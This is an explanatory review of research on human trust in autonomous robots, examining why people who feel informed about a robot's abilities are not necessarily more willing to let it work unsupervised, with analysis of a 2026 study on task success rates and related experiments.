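# Trust in autonomous robots: why feeling informed and being willing to delegate can differ

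## What does it mean to trust a robot the right amount?

Researchers who study trust in autonomous robots ask when people let a robot act on its own, when they refuse, and whether those choices fit what the robot can do. They belong to human factors research and human-robot interaction, the fields that study how people work with machines. The subject grew out of older research on autopilots and automatic plant controllers, and still uses much of the vocabulary from that research.

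An owner might ask a robot to put a vase away on a shelf, an example from *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied how people without robotics training interpret a robot's test results. The owner can stay and watch, ready to catch the vase, or she can leave the room, or she can put the vase away herself.

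Four things about her are easy to confuse. Perceived information sufficiency is her judgement that she has enough information to assess the robot's ability at this task. Expected success is how likely she thinks the vase is to reach the shelf unbroken. Comfort with delegation is her stated willingness to let the robot do the job on its own. Delegation is handing over the job and leaving.

Suppose a robot's owner has watched it drop four out of five vases. She has plenty of information, expects it to break another, and stays in the room or refuses to let it try. Now suppose she knows nothing about the robot, is late for work, and calls out "yes, go ahead" from the hallway. She has delegated the task even though she would admit that she cannot judge the robot. A questionnaire can measure how informed, confident, and comfortable an owner feels. Sheidlower and colleagues, for instance, gave participants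 separate statements about having enough information, being confident of success, feeling comfortable with the robot doing the task at home, and trusting it to work alone. To learn whether an owner delegates, researchers have to observe what she does with a real vase.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of several decades of work on people and automatic systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Researchers still use this as their working definition. If a robot could not fail, or if its owner had nothing to lose, the owner would not need to trust it.

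Reliance is what a person does with the robot, whether using it, following it, or leaving it alone. Delegation is reliance without supervision. An owner who hovers over the robot, ready to step in, relies on it to some extent but has not delegated.

Other writers define trust differently. The most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Some go further and define trust as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See object that if trust means the intention or the act, researchers can't separate its effect from the effects of workload or self-confidence. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.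 In the vase example, the owner believes that the robot has handled glasses without dropping them, and this belief shapes her attitude that it will get the vase up safely. She then decides to let it try, and she leaves.

Factors other than trust can intervene at each step between trusting automation and relying on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People's confidence in their own skill also matters. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though it copied their own past behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did. In another study they cite, by Dzindolet and colleagues, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave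 the automated aids unused. On this view, trust influences reliance but does not determine it, so researchers who measure only one should be cautious about drawing conclusions about the other.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Whether someone trusts a robot the right amount depends as much on the robot as on the person. Lee and See use three terms to describe the fit between the two.

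Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a robot and how well the robot performs. An owner who expects nine safe placements in ten, from a robot that manages nine in ten, is well calibrated. If the robot manages only five, she overtrusts it. If she expects five from the robot that manages nine, she undertrusts it, which Lee and See call distrust. (In practice an attitude and a success rate come in different units, which makes the match harder to score than this suggests.)

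Resolution is how much a person's trust varies with the robot's ability. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time with plastic cups and 45% of the time with vases, an owner who expects 70% for both is right on average, provided she asks for both equally often. But she underestimates the robot with cups and overestimates it with vases, so she either supervises it with the cups unnecessarily or lets it handle the vases unsupervised. She would still seem well calibrated to anyone who compared only her average trust with the robot's average performance.

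Specificity is the degree to which trust depends on the robot's particular functions and on the situation at a given time. An owner whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the robot's grip but doubts its ability to detect where the shelf ends. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it drops in the evening, when the kitchen is too dim for the camera, and rises again in the morning. An owner whose trust has low specificity trusts all of the robot's functions equally throughout the day.

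For delegation, resolution and specificity probably matter more than overall calibration, because an owner decides whether to leave a robot alone in a particular situation, such as with a certain vase on a certain shelf on a given night.

### Why more trust is not the aim

The terms for relying on automation too much or too little come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the automation properly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. They use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how that affects the people left to supervise it.

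Lee and See give examples of the first two. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control as it crashed an Airbus A320. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Overtrust tends to produce the first sort of failure and undertrust the second, but the sequence from belief to behaviour implies that neither has to.

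Experience often fails to correct too little or too much trust. A person who distrusts a machine tends not to use it, so she sees little of what it can do and her trust has no chance to grow. Lee and See point out that this problem is worst for machines that carry out actions, because people can't observe how they perform until somebody relies on them. A person who trusts a machine highly may check on it less, and her trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In the experiments Lee and See review, people who only had to monitor an automatic system caught almost all of its failures, while people who had several tasks at once missed many. A householder who delegates to a robot is in a similar position to the second group, because she delegates in order to get on with something else.

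So they first advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They even suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, if people can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it. A bad outcome, such as a broken vase, doesn't prove that the trust was misplaced, because it can be reasonable to rely on imperfect automation knowing that it will sometimes fail.

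This emphasis has become more common as the machines have spread. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Trust is Enough?* that raising trust was once a sensible goal because it got people to adopt new technology, but that researchers now also have to address overreliance. They suggest that a person's general readiness to trust a technology should be moderate to high, and they treat complete trust as a possible warning sign. That seems a fair default, but whether a trust rating is too high or too low can only be judged by comparing it with what the system can do.

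### From pumps to household robots

Ergonomics researchers have studied calibrated trust since the 1980s, and Bonnie Muir did much to define the subject. In 1987 she argued that designers and trainers could help users match their trust to a machine's trustworthiness by making that trustworthiness easier to perceive, giving users a realistic standard to judge it by, helping them decide which jobs to hand over, and finding and correcting specific mistaken beliefs. Her advice still seems sound for a kitchen robot.

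In Muir's best-known experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996), people supervised a simulated milk pasteurising plant and could leave control to the automation or take over by hand. Operators used the automation they trusted and rejected the automation they distrusted, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance.

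The pair also found that distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component in the same plant. If that carries over to robots, it could be a problem for a household robot that uses one arm and one model for everything. An owner who sees it fumble a vase may stop trusting it with cups, even though it handles cups very well.

Not all of this early work has held up. Muir and Moray reported that operators' trust began with faith, a general belief that the machine would cope, then shifted to dependability, meaning consistent behaviour, and only later to predictability, meaning that operators could anticipate what it would do. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the pasteuriser and repeated the experiment, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students. Dependability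 was the best predictor of trust throughout, and faults had a relatively small effect in the pasteuriser task. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, likewise found that faith was not the best predictor. The sample was small in at least the first rerun, and the dispute is mostly about which belief best predicts trust at each stage. Other studies that Lee and See review support the broader link between trust and use, but the replications are a reason not to rely on Muir and Moray for the details of how trust develops.

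A larger difference between the pump and the robot is that the pump did only one job, and the operators trained on it before the main experiment began. They could therefore judge it by how it had behaved at that job. In 2004, Lee and See expected trust to become critical for consumer products, including personal robots. Since then, engineers have changed how they control robots, which has made it harder for owners to judge them.

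A robot foundation model is a general-purpose learned model that controls a robot and lets it attempt a wide range of physical tasks on request. It turns camera images and an instruction, given in words or as a picture of the desired result, into movements, usually of the gripper. RT-2 (2023) and OpenVLA (2024) are examples. Larger models and more varied training data tend to improve both performance and the ability to cope with new tasks. An owner can ask for almost anything she can put into words, and Sheidlower and colleagues think people will inevitably ask for tasks that nobody has trained or tested the model on. For example, she might ask the robot to move a vase when the engineers who built the model have tried it only on cans, pots and aubergines.

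The owner has to judge from indirect evidence. The most common kind is the task success rate, the share of attempts at a task that the robot completes, which engineers read as a rough probability of success. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a robot that has succeeded at a similar task four times out of five, or 80%. But performance on one task is not always a guide to performance on another, even a similar one. A robot that can set down a can may not be able to set down a vase. Five attempts are also very few. A robot that succeeds only half the time in the long run will still succeed at least four times out of five in about 19% of such tests.

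The robot may also give her an estimate of its chances of succeeding at the new task. This directly addresses her question, but it is a forecast, and she also has to decide how much to trust it.

A failure case is a description in words of how a robot failed, or may fail, at a task. Engineers report failure cases less often than success rates. If a robot has an 80% success rate at moving a vase, its owner can expect it to fail about one time in five, but she cannot tell from the rate how it will fail. The robot might stop halfway with the vase held safely in its gripper, or pick up the wrong object, and she could leave the room and lose only time. But if it is likely to drop the vase, she will want to stand close enough to catch it.

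## Do people who say they know enough also let the robot act alone?

Sheidlower and colleagues came closest to answering this question in a February 2026 study. When they gave people more information about a robot, people felt better informed but only slightly more comfortable letting it do the task. However, nobody in the study handed a task to a real robot, and some of the published figures are harder to compare than they look.

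### The online study

The researchers recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101, 74 of whom had little or no experience with robots. Each person judged 16 tasks that robots had attempted in research projects. Nearly all were kitchen chores, such as closing an oven door or moving a salt shaker onto a plate.

Before each task, participants could see up to four types of information. The researchers presented two as the robot's own estimates of how often it would succeed at the task and how it might fail. The other two were the actual success rate and an actual failure from a similar task that the robot had supposedly tried before. Each participant saw all 16 possible combinations, from no information to all four types.

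In one task, the robot had to put a Coke can in a basket. A participant who received all four types read that the robot estimated it would succeed three times out of five, and that it might drop the can on the counter. She also read that it had put an aubergine in a pot seven times out of ten, and had failed by missing the aubergine and hitting the sink. She then rated several statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

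The statement "I have enough information to assess the robot's ability to perform this task" measured perceived information sufficiency. Two other statements measured comfort with delegation. One was about whether participants would feel comfortable having the robot do the task in their own home. The other was "I trust the robot to do the task on its own", which counts here as a measure of comfort, despite the word "trust", because it is about the robot working alone.

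Next she watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers picked the outcome at random according to the task's true success rate, so the can reached the basket for roughly three participants in five. She then rated a few more statements, including "I would let the robot do the task again", and went on to the next task.

### What changed people's answers

Participants who had more types of information tended to agree more strongly that they had enough (r = .265). The number of information types accounted for about 7% of the variation in those answers, but only about 1% of the variation in answers about comfort at home (R² = .008) and about trusting the robot on its own (R² = .011).

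Success rates and failure cases both made people feel better informed, though success rates had a larger effect. High success rates also made people more comfortable, but failure cases did not, whether they came from the robot's estimate or from its past.

| Information | Felt better informed | More comfortable | Predicted outcomes better | Called it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimated success rate | Yes | Yes, if the rate was high | Yes | 79% |
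| Robot's estimated failure cases | Yes | No | No | 63% |
| Success rate on a similar task | Yes | Yes, if the rate was high | No | 84% |
| Failure cases on a similar task | Yes | No | No | 71% |

The gap between feeling informed and being willing to delegate is clearest with failure cases. Participants who read how a robot might fail felt they knew more about it, and most called such information useful, but they were no more willing to have the robot in their kitchen. That may be sensible, since some of the failures, such as pushing a pot towards the edge of the stove, are good reasons not to leave the robot unattended.

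### How large is the gap?

Comparing seven per cent with one per cent is fair only if both figures come from the same kind of data. The paper's F values can be used to check this. F is a test statistic that grows with the strength of a relationship and the amount of data, so for a relationship with a single predictor, the number of observations is roughly F × (1 − R²) / R² + 2.

F is 13.107 for comfort at home, which gives about 1,630 observations, and 17.439 for trusting the robot on its own, which gives about 1,570. The 101 people answered each statement for 16 tasks, making 1,616 answers per statement, so both F values must come from the individual answers. Rounding explains the small differences from 1,616.

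The sufficiency figure almost certainly also uses more than one data point per participant. With one average per participant, a correlation of .265 would turn up by chance about 0.7% of the time, but the researchers report a probability below 0.1%, which requires more data. So the 7% and the 1% can be compared.

Squaring the correlations makes the gap look wider than it is, because it shrinks small correlations the most. Standard deviations (a measure of spread) allow a more intuitive comparison. Every participant saw every combination once, so the number of information types has a standard deviation of exactly one. Each correlation is therefore also the number of standard deviations an answer shifts for each type of information added. Going from none to all four would raise sufficiency by about 1.1 standard deviations, comfort at home by about 0.36, and trust in the robot on its own by about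 0.42, assuming that the relationships are straight lines and that both of the weak ones slope upwards. Comfort would then rise about a third as much as sufficiency.

Some of the remaining gap may come from differences between people. One person may be happy with any robot in the house and another with none, and an information box will do little to change that. These differences add variation to the comfort answers that information cannot explain. If people differ more in their general comfort with robots than in how easily they feel informed, the relationship with comfort will look weaker for that reason alone. Comparing each participant only with herself would remove the problem.

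A second problem is that counting types of information doesn't distinguish good news from bad. If a robot reports that it succeeds at making toast only one time in five, that is useful to its owner, but it should make her less comfortable letting the robot act alone. If good and bad news partly cancel out, the amount of information will predict comfort poorly, even when people pay close attention to the content.

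Sheidlower and colleagues also looked at the success rates themselves and found that higher rates went with more comfort, with an R² of .26 for both statements, far above the 1%. But F is about 32.5 in both cases, which by the same formula gives only about 94 observations, so these cannot be the individual answers. They are probably averages of some kind, and averaging removes much of the variation between individuals, which makes the remaining relationship look stronger. The success rate very likely matters more for comfort than the amount of information does, since the separate comparisons of high and low rates also suggest this, but we can't tell how much more from these two figures.

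Sheidlower and colleagues report how the amount of information relates to sufficiency and to comfort, but not the correlation between sufficiency and comfort, which is the most important number for this question. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the people who felt well informed were also the people who would let the robot work alone. The two answers could be closely correlated even though information affects one more than the other. It would help a great deal to count how often someone who agreed that she had enough information also agreed, in the same pair of answers, that she trusted the robot to do the task on its own. The 1,616 pairs of answers needed for that count already exist.

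### Could participants predict what the robot would do?

Sheidlower and colleagues checked whether participants were actually informed by comparing their expectations with what happened in the videos. Of the four types of information, only the robot's estimate of its success rate significantly improved their predictions. When they saw that estimate, participants were right 61.9% of the time.

This score is unimpressive. The paper lists a success rate for each task, from 20% for making toast to 100% for wiping a cutting board, with an average of about 66%. Someone who guessed "success" every time would therefore be right about 66% of the time, while someone who used the estimate to predict the more likely outcome would be right about 76% of the time. For people who could see the estimate, 76% is the better standard because they needed no other knowledge to reach it.

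However, part of the shortfall comes from how the researchers scored the answers. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task"; they were never asked to predict success or failure. The researchers counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success, and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure.

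Participants who answered "neutral" made no prediction, but they were marked wrong whenever the robot succeeded. If neutral answers were spread evenly over the tasks, they would count as correct only about 34% of the time. If a fifth of all answers were neutral, the rest would have to be right about 69% of the time to produce the overall score of 61.9%. An accuracy of 69% is slightly better than always guessing success.

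The wording creates a similar problem for people who did take a side. Being confident is a higher standard than thinking success is more likely than not. One participant said that an estimate below 70% "felt iffy", so she could easily decline to call herself confident in a robot at 60% while still expecting it to succeed. A participant who consistently used 80% as the minimum estimate for being confident would score about 67% by this method. So 61.9% probably understates how well people could predict the robot, though it is not evidence that they predicted it well.

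The similar tasks were a much worse guide, which helps to explain why information about them did not improve predictions. For eight of the 16 tasks, the similar task was misleading because the robot usually succeeded at one and usually failed at the other. For example, the robot succeeded four times out of five at putting soup in the refrigerator but only one time out of five at putting away a bottle of tea, and each served as the "similar task" for the other. A participant who always bet according to the similar task's success rate would be right about 49% of the time, no better than tossing a coin.

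In nine of the 16 pairs, robots running different models did the two tasks, although participants read that "the robot" had done both. A real owner would be reading about her own robot.

Even so, a high success rate on the similar task made participants more comfortable, and 84% of them called this type of information useful, the largest share for any of the four types. This is a stronger reason for concern than the gap between sufficiency and comfort, because people felt informed and reassured by information that could not help them in this set of tasks. But nineteen participants mentioned that the value of past performance depended on how similar the tasks were, and one said they would disregard the data and "just use my gut" if the tasks were not that similar.

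The robot's estimates, by contrast, were unrealistically accurate. Sheidlower and colleagues used the robot's success rate in real tests of each task both as its estimate and to choose which video to show, so the estimate always matched the robot's chance of success in the study. Outside the study, a robot has to predict its performance on tasks it may never have tried, and people might learn to discount predictions that are often wrong.

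The underlying test results were also thin: eleven of the 16 rates rest on only five attempts, four on ten, and one on twelve.

Sheidlower and colleagues raise another possible sign of poor calibration. When participants expressed the most confidence in a robot, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. But there was little room for a higher average, because only one task had a rate above 80%. To test whether people reserve their highest confidence for reliable robots, researchers would need to include more robots that rarely fail.

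### Nothing to lose

Under Lee and See's definition, a person can trust only when they have something to lose. The participants had nothing to lose, because they only watched a recording of someone else's kitchen set-up, imagined the robot arm in their own homes, and agreed or disagreed with a statement. Their answers therefore measure stated comfort rather than trust in this sense. The study also measured each aspect of comfort with a single statement, so it has the usual weaknesses of single-item measures.

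It is hard to guess which way this biases the results. People might be braver about an imaginary robot than a real one, since agreeing has no consequences. Or they might be more cautious, because an imaginary robot saves them no work. Most of the chores were also fairly harmless, and people's willingness to delegate depends on the stakes. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), participants ranked a fully autonomous robot last for fetching medications and for preparing a snack for a child with allergies. For tasks like those, a good success rate might raise comfort even less. Sheidlower and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to safety-critical tasks.

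They also point out that they presented the information only as text. Participants encountered each task only once. An owner who asks for the same chore every evening soon sees for herself how well the robot does it, so after a month the robot's estimate may matter less to her.

### What people still wanted to know

At the end of the online study, participants described how they had used the information and what else would have helped. They were split, with 31 responses favouring real data on past performance and 30 favouring estimates. Some who preferred real data wanted evidence of what the robot had done, while people who preferred estimates liked that the estimate concerned the task they had asked for. Others used one type of information to back up another.

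The most common request, from 38 people, was for more of the same kinds of information. The next most common was for information about the robot's physical abilities, such as its strength, dexterity and sensors. Thirty-one responses mentioned the task itself, for example how hard it would be for a robot. Thirteen people wanted to see the robot's real results on the requested task, and eight wanted to watch it make repeated attempts.

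Participants also often asked about failures, although they had rated failure cases as less useful than success rates. Twenty-three responses were about failure rates or what a failure might damage, seven were about how bad a failure could be, and five were about whether the robot could recover. The failure cases in the study were short descriptions, such as "trying to pick up the wrong object", that left out most of this information. Failure cases might affect comfort more if they included the consequences of the failure and how often it happens.

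The researchers then took a robot arm to the lobby of a university building and had it repeatedly put soup cans on a shelf in front of passers-by. The arm ran a policy trained only on this task with Diffusion Policy, a method that learns from demonstrations, rather than a foundation model. It usually succeeded but sometimes missed the can, pushed it into the shelf or dropped it on the table. Fourteen people watched and answered a short questionnaire.

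Again, a large majority called all four types of information useful. This time the researchers found no significant differences between the types, but with only 14 people they could have detected only a large difference. The questionnaire had no questions about whether people had enough information or would be comfortable with the robot at home, so the lobby study can't confirm the gap between the two.

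The responses suggest what people think about when the robot is in front of them. People asked how much space it would take up and how much installation it would need, which nobody had brought up online. They were also more specific about damage. One worried about a can landing on "my ceramic tile floor", and another asked whether a failure would hurt anyone. Only two asked for more of the information already provided. When the researchers asked how they would decide whether a robot was good enough to want, people generally said it should be very capable and safe, and three said it should be about as good as a person.

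Together with the online answers, this complicates the idea of having "enough information". A participant can agree that she has enough information to assess whether the robot will get the can onto the shelf, but still not have enough to decide whether to leave it alone in her kitchen. The sufficiency statement covers only the robot's ability to perform the task, not what might happen to the floor.

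### Other studies that measure both

No study since then appears to have asked the same people both questions about a robot's ability. A few have asked people how well they understood a robot and how much they trusted or accepted it, and those questions are similar enough to compare.

The largest study is *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024), which developed a questionnaire on how transparent people find a robot. In its second experiment, 901 people who spoke English, German or Italian watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, behaving either transparently or opaquely. They then rated 26 statements, including "I feel informed about the robot's activities". They also rated their trust in the robot's performance and their acceptance of robots.

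The transparent robot scored 2.91 standard deviations higher on the group of statements about explanations, which includes the one about feeling informed. Trust in its performance rose by 0.73 and acceptance by 0.44, which are sizable effects but much smaller than the first. In Sheidlower and colleagues' data, too, people's sense of being informed changed more than their willingness to have the robot around.

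Some of that difference is expected because one video shows the robot explaining itself and the other doesn't. People who agree that the first robot gives clearer explanations are simply describing what they saw. The statements also concern what the robot is doing and why, not how likely it is to succeed. A robot can drop a vase even after clearly explaining that it is about to pick it up.

Transparency and trust also did not always rise together across the three language groups. German speakers found the robot slightly more transparent than English speakers did, but trusted its performance less. This is weak evidence, because Angelopoulos and colleagues found signs that the groups used the scale differently, which makes their average scores hard to compare.

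In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 participants steered a real robot arm with a game controller while the robot predicted which object they wanted and helped them reach it. In some rounds, the robot gave no information about its prediction. In others, a screen marked either the predicted object or every candidate with a confidence score. Two further versions gave the same information in speech.

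Each of these displays helped people and the robot agree on the target sooner, but their effect on trust was less consistent. When participants sorted recycling on a cluttered table, marking a single object raised their trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale, but marking all the candidates with scores made no significant difference. When they put groceries on a shelf, none of the displays raised trust significantly. But marking a single object still raised average trust from 4.40 to 5.28, nearly as much as in the sorting task, and a study with more than 25 people might have found that increase significant.

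More detail did not reliably bring more trust, even though some people felt it helped them understand. One participant liked the confidence scores in the shelving task because they made the robot's reasoning clear, but ignored them when sorting. But when participants compared pictures with speech at the end, they said pictures helped them understand the robot's plan better and made them trust it more. Belsare and colleagues cannot show whether understanding or trust would lead to delegation, because participants kept their hands on the controller throughout.

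*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people as they used a navigation robot over three weeks. They described coming to understand its movements and handing over more to it. One woman learned that when the robot stopped and made small corrections, it was looking for a way around an obstacle. One man resisted at first because he wanted to act independently, but by the second week he was pressing the buttons that let the robot take over in noisy and crowded places.

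These people had something to lose, and they actually let the robot act. Their understanding and delegation grew together, which is more encouraging than the online results. But their familiarity and trust also grew, and one participant who reported delegating to the robot completely by the second and third weeks cited both as reasons. Interviews with a few people cannot separate the effect of knowing more about the robot from the effect of walking with it safely for two weeks.

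## Why would feeling informed and being willing to delegate come apart?

A gap between feeling informed and being willing to delegate can be reasonable, but it can also be a mistake if people overestimate what they know or feel at ease for reasons unrelated to the robot's performance.

### What it costs to watch

Suppose that watching the robot costs its owner an amount s in time and attention, and that by watching she can always step in and prevent a loss L. If the robot succeeds with probability p, leaving it alone costs her (1 − p) × L on average. She does better to leave when this is less than s, which means when

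p > 1 − s/L.

Suppose watching a robot costs its user €2. If a mistake would break a €40 vase, she should leave the robot alone only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time. If a mistake would make a mess that costs €4 to clean up, a success rate above 50% is enough. If she knows that the robot succeeds 80% of the time at both jobs, leaving it alone would cost her €8 on average with the vase and €0.80 with the mess. She should therefore watch it only when the vase is at risk, even though she knows as much about one job as the other.

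The formula applies only if she catches every failure. If she would save the vase only half the time, watching is worth half as much and the threshold falls to 90%. The formula also leaves out the option of doing the job herself. If putting the vase on the shelf takes 50 cents' worth of her time, she should do it herself unless the robot succeeds more than 98.75% of the time. So she could know that a robot is very good at handling vases and still have no reason to use it for this.

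### More evidence can be bad news

The amount of evidence about a robot is also separate from what the evidence shows. Suppose an owner starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After she sees the robot succeed k times in n attempts, she should expect a success rate of (k + 1)/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The table applies this rule to three test results and includes the standard deviation, which measures how unsure she should still be.

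| Test result | Expected success rate | Standard deviation | With the €4 mess | With the €40 vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 successes in 5 | 71% | 16 points | Leave | Watch |
| 40 successes in 50 | 79% | 6 points | Leave | Watch |
| 20 successes in 50 | 40% | 7 points | Watch | Watch |

She learns much more from 20 successes in 50 attempts than from four in five, but she should be less comfortable delegating. She also learns more from 40 in 50 than from four in five, but neither of her decisions changes. Even a perfect record may not be enough, since five successes in five give an expected success rate of 86%, and she would need to see 19 in a row before leaving the robot with the vase. An owner with good reason to expect robots to be reliable would need to see fewer.

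Sheidlower and colleagues predicted that people would report more comfort as they received more information, partly because earlier research had found that transparency can increase trust. But a sensible person cannot expect information to make her more comfortable about the robot's chances of success, because that expectation should already have made her more comfortable.

Suppose the success rates of a large group of owners' robots are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With only a €3 spill at risk, delegating is worthwhile if the robot succeeds more than 33% of the time. Before any test, each owner expects a success rate of 50% and leaves her robot alone. After each has watched 50 attempts, about a third find that their robot falls below the threshold and start supervising it. The information has reduced delegation by about a third and left the owners better off on average. With the €40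 vase at risk, nobody delegates before the test and about 4% do afterwards.

Sensible reasoning alone could therefore explain why comfort rose so little in the household-task study. But the participants may not have reasoned this way, and there is good evidence from research on other topics that people misjudge how much they know.

### Feeling informed too easily

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. For four items, they wrote a step-by-step account of the mechanism,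 answered a question that required understanding it, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower once they had tried to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found this overestimation in children and experts too.

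One explanation, from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. If so, a robot that takes spoken requests should be especially misleading, because operating it takes almost no knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. An owner might therefore feel informed because she can ask her robot for its success rate at any time, even if she never does.

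The illusion affects delegation only indirectly. Someone can badly misunderstand how a zip works and still correctly expect it to close. Similarly, an owner who has watched her robot shelve a hundred vases doesn't need to understand its gripper to let it shelve another. Her understanding matters more when she asks for something new, because she has to predict the result from how she thinks the robot works. One way to test her understanding would be to have her write down, step by step, how the robot will find, grip and release the vase, and then ask her again whether she has enough information.

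People can also feel informed because they don't notice what is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher had 1,261 people in the United States read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another school or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate, and one neutral piece of information. Everyone else read the neutral piece and only one side's three arguments, and had no way of knowing there were others.

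The people who had read roughly half the information found it as adequate as the control group found the full set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.00 (95% confidence interval about ±0.02). They felt equally competent to decide and were more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65). Yet their recommendation depended heavily on which half they had read. In the control group, 55% favoured merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who had read only the arguments against it.

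Some participants then read the missing half. About a third of them changed their recommendation, and their average confidence fell from 71 to 67.

Gehlbach and colleagues' measure of adequacy has one weakness. Its five questions covered whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy, as well as whether there was enough of it. A reader could rate three good arguments highly on most of these without thinking the information was complete. But participants also answered a single question about whether they understood enough of the key details to make a good decision, and those ratings averaged roughly two-thirds of the scale however much people had read.

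This seems to conflict with the household-task study, where people felt better informed when they had more information. The studies' designs probably explain the difference. Sheidlower and colleagues showed each participant every combination, so someone looking at an empty information box knew what it could have contained. Each of Gehlbach's participants began with one version and had nothing to compare it with. An owner reading a single product page is in a similar position. If the page lists only the robot's successes, she may feel as well informed as she would if it also listed the failures, and more confident.

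How informed people feel also depends on how much they want to know. *The More Insufficient, the More Avoidance*, a paper on how people seek information about acute risks, describes information insufficiency as the gap between what people know and what they would need to know to feel sure enough of their judgement. *From fear to facts*, a paper on outbreaks of flu-like illness, cites earlier findings that worried and anxious people feel this gap more strongly.

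If higher stakes make people feel less informed about a robot, an owner may feel uninformed and refuse to delegate when she is anxious about her vase, but feel informed and delegate happily when the object is a plastic cup, even though she has the same evidence in both cases. Her two answers would be correlated because both depend on what she stands to lose. A researcher who found this correlation could easily conclude, wrongly, that giving her more information would make her delegate.

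### Comfort that comes from something else

An owner may also be comfortable with a robot, or uneasy about it, for reasons unrelated to how well it performs. One of the better reasons is what she thinks the robot is trying to achieve, which Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) call inferred intention. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, they studied it with an online game. In each round, players either let a simulated drone choose where to fly or gave up points to steer it themselves. High scorers had a chance of a $10 bonus, so the choices had small stakes.

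The game had 400 players. Half believed that another person was steering the drone, so the results about robots come from the other 200. In the first task, the drone photographed targets in different weather. Each player had one of four drones, either capable or less capable and either risk-seeking or cautious. A capable drone always succeeded in clear weather and 66% of the time in a thunderstorm. A less capable one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. After five rounds, players moved on to mapping terrain and fighting fires, where they no longer saw the results.

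Players delegated more often when they thought the drone was capable. Their beliefs about its appetite for risk mattered as well, but in opposite directions for different players. Those who preferred the riskier option themselves delegated more to a drone that they thought took risks, while cautious players delegated less to it. A statistical model that used only players' overall trust in the drone predicted their decisions clearly worse than one that included capability and intention. (The simpler model also left out the players' own preferences, so part of its disadvantage may come from that.)

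The players also seem to have judged capability and intention separately. Their estimates of capability changed less when they moved to mapping, which required the same ability to take photographs in bad weather. Their estimates of intention changed less when they moved to firefighting, which involved the same choice between safe and risky locations.

A person can know enough to assess a robot's ability and still have good reason not to delegate to it. For example, a cautious player has good grounds for overriding a skilled drone that flies into thunderstorms for extra targets. Similarly, a household robot might be able to put a vase on any shelf but tend to use the nearest one, where the cat sleeps and could knock it over. An owner who knows this has good reason to supervise the robot.

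Xie and colleagues also compared the two halves of their sample. The same software controlled the drone for both groups, but one group thought a person was steering it. That group reported more trust but did not delegate significantly more often.

*Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which people's beliefs about who controlled a robot had a similarly limited effect. The researchers invited 33 people to a house where a Pepper robot asked them to show identification, feed a cat, play Sudoku and dance. They told 16 participants that Pepper was autonomous and 17 that a person was controlling it. In fact, a person always triggered its behaviour.

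People who believed that Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere (6.36 compared with 5.16), but not as significantly more capable, reliable or ethical. They were also not significantly more likely to do what it asked: 13 of the 16 showed identification, compared with 12 of the 17 in the other group. When participants held up a bottle labelled as diluted cleaning solution, Pepper approved it for the cat's water. Of the 33 participants, 24 filled the bowl, but this count does not show which of the two bottles they used.

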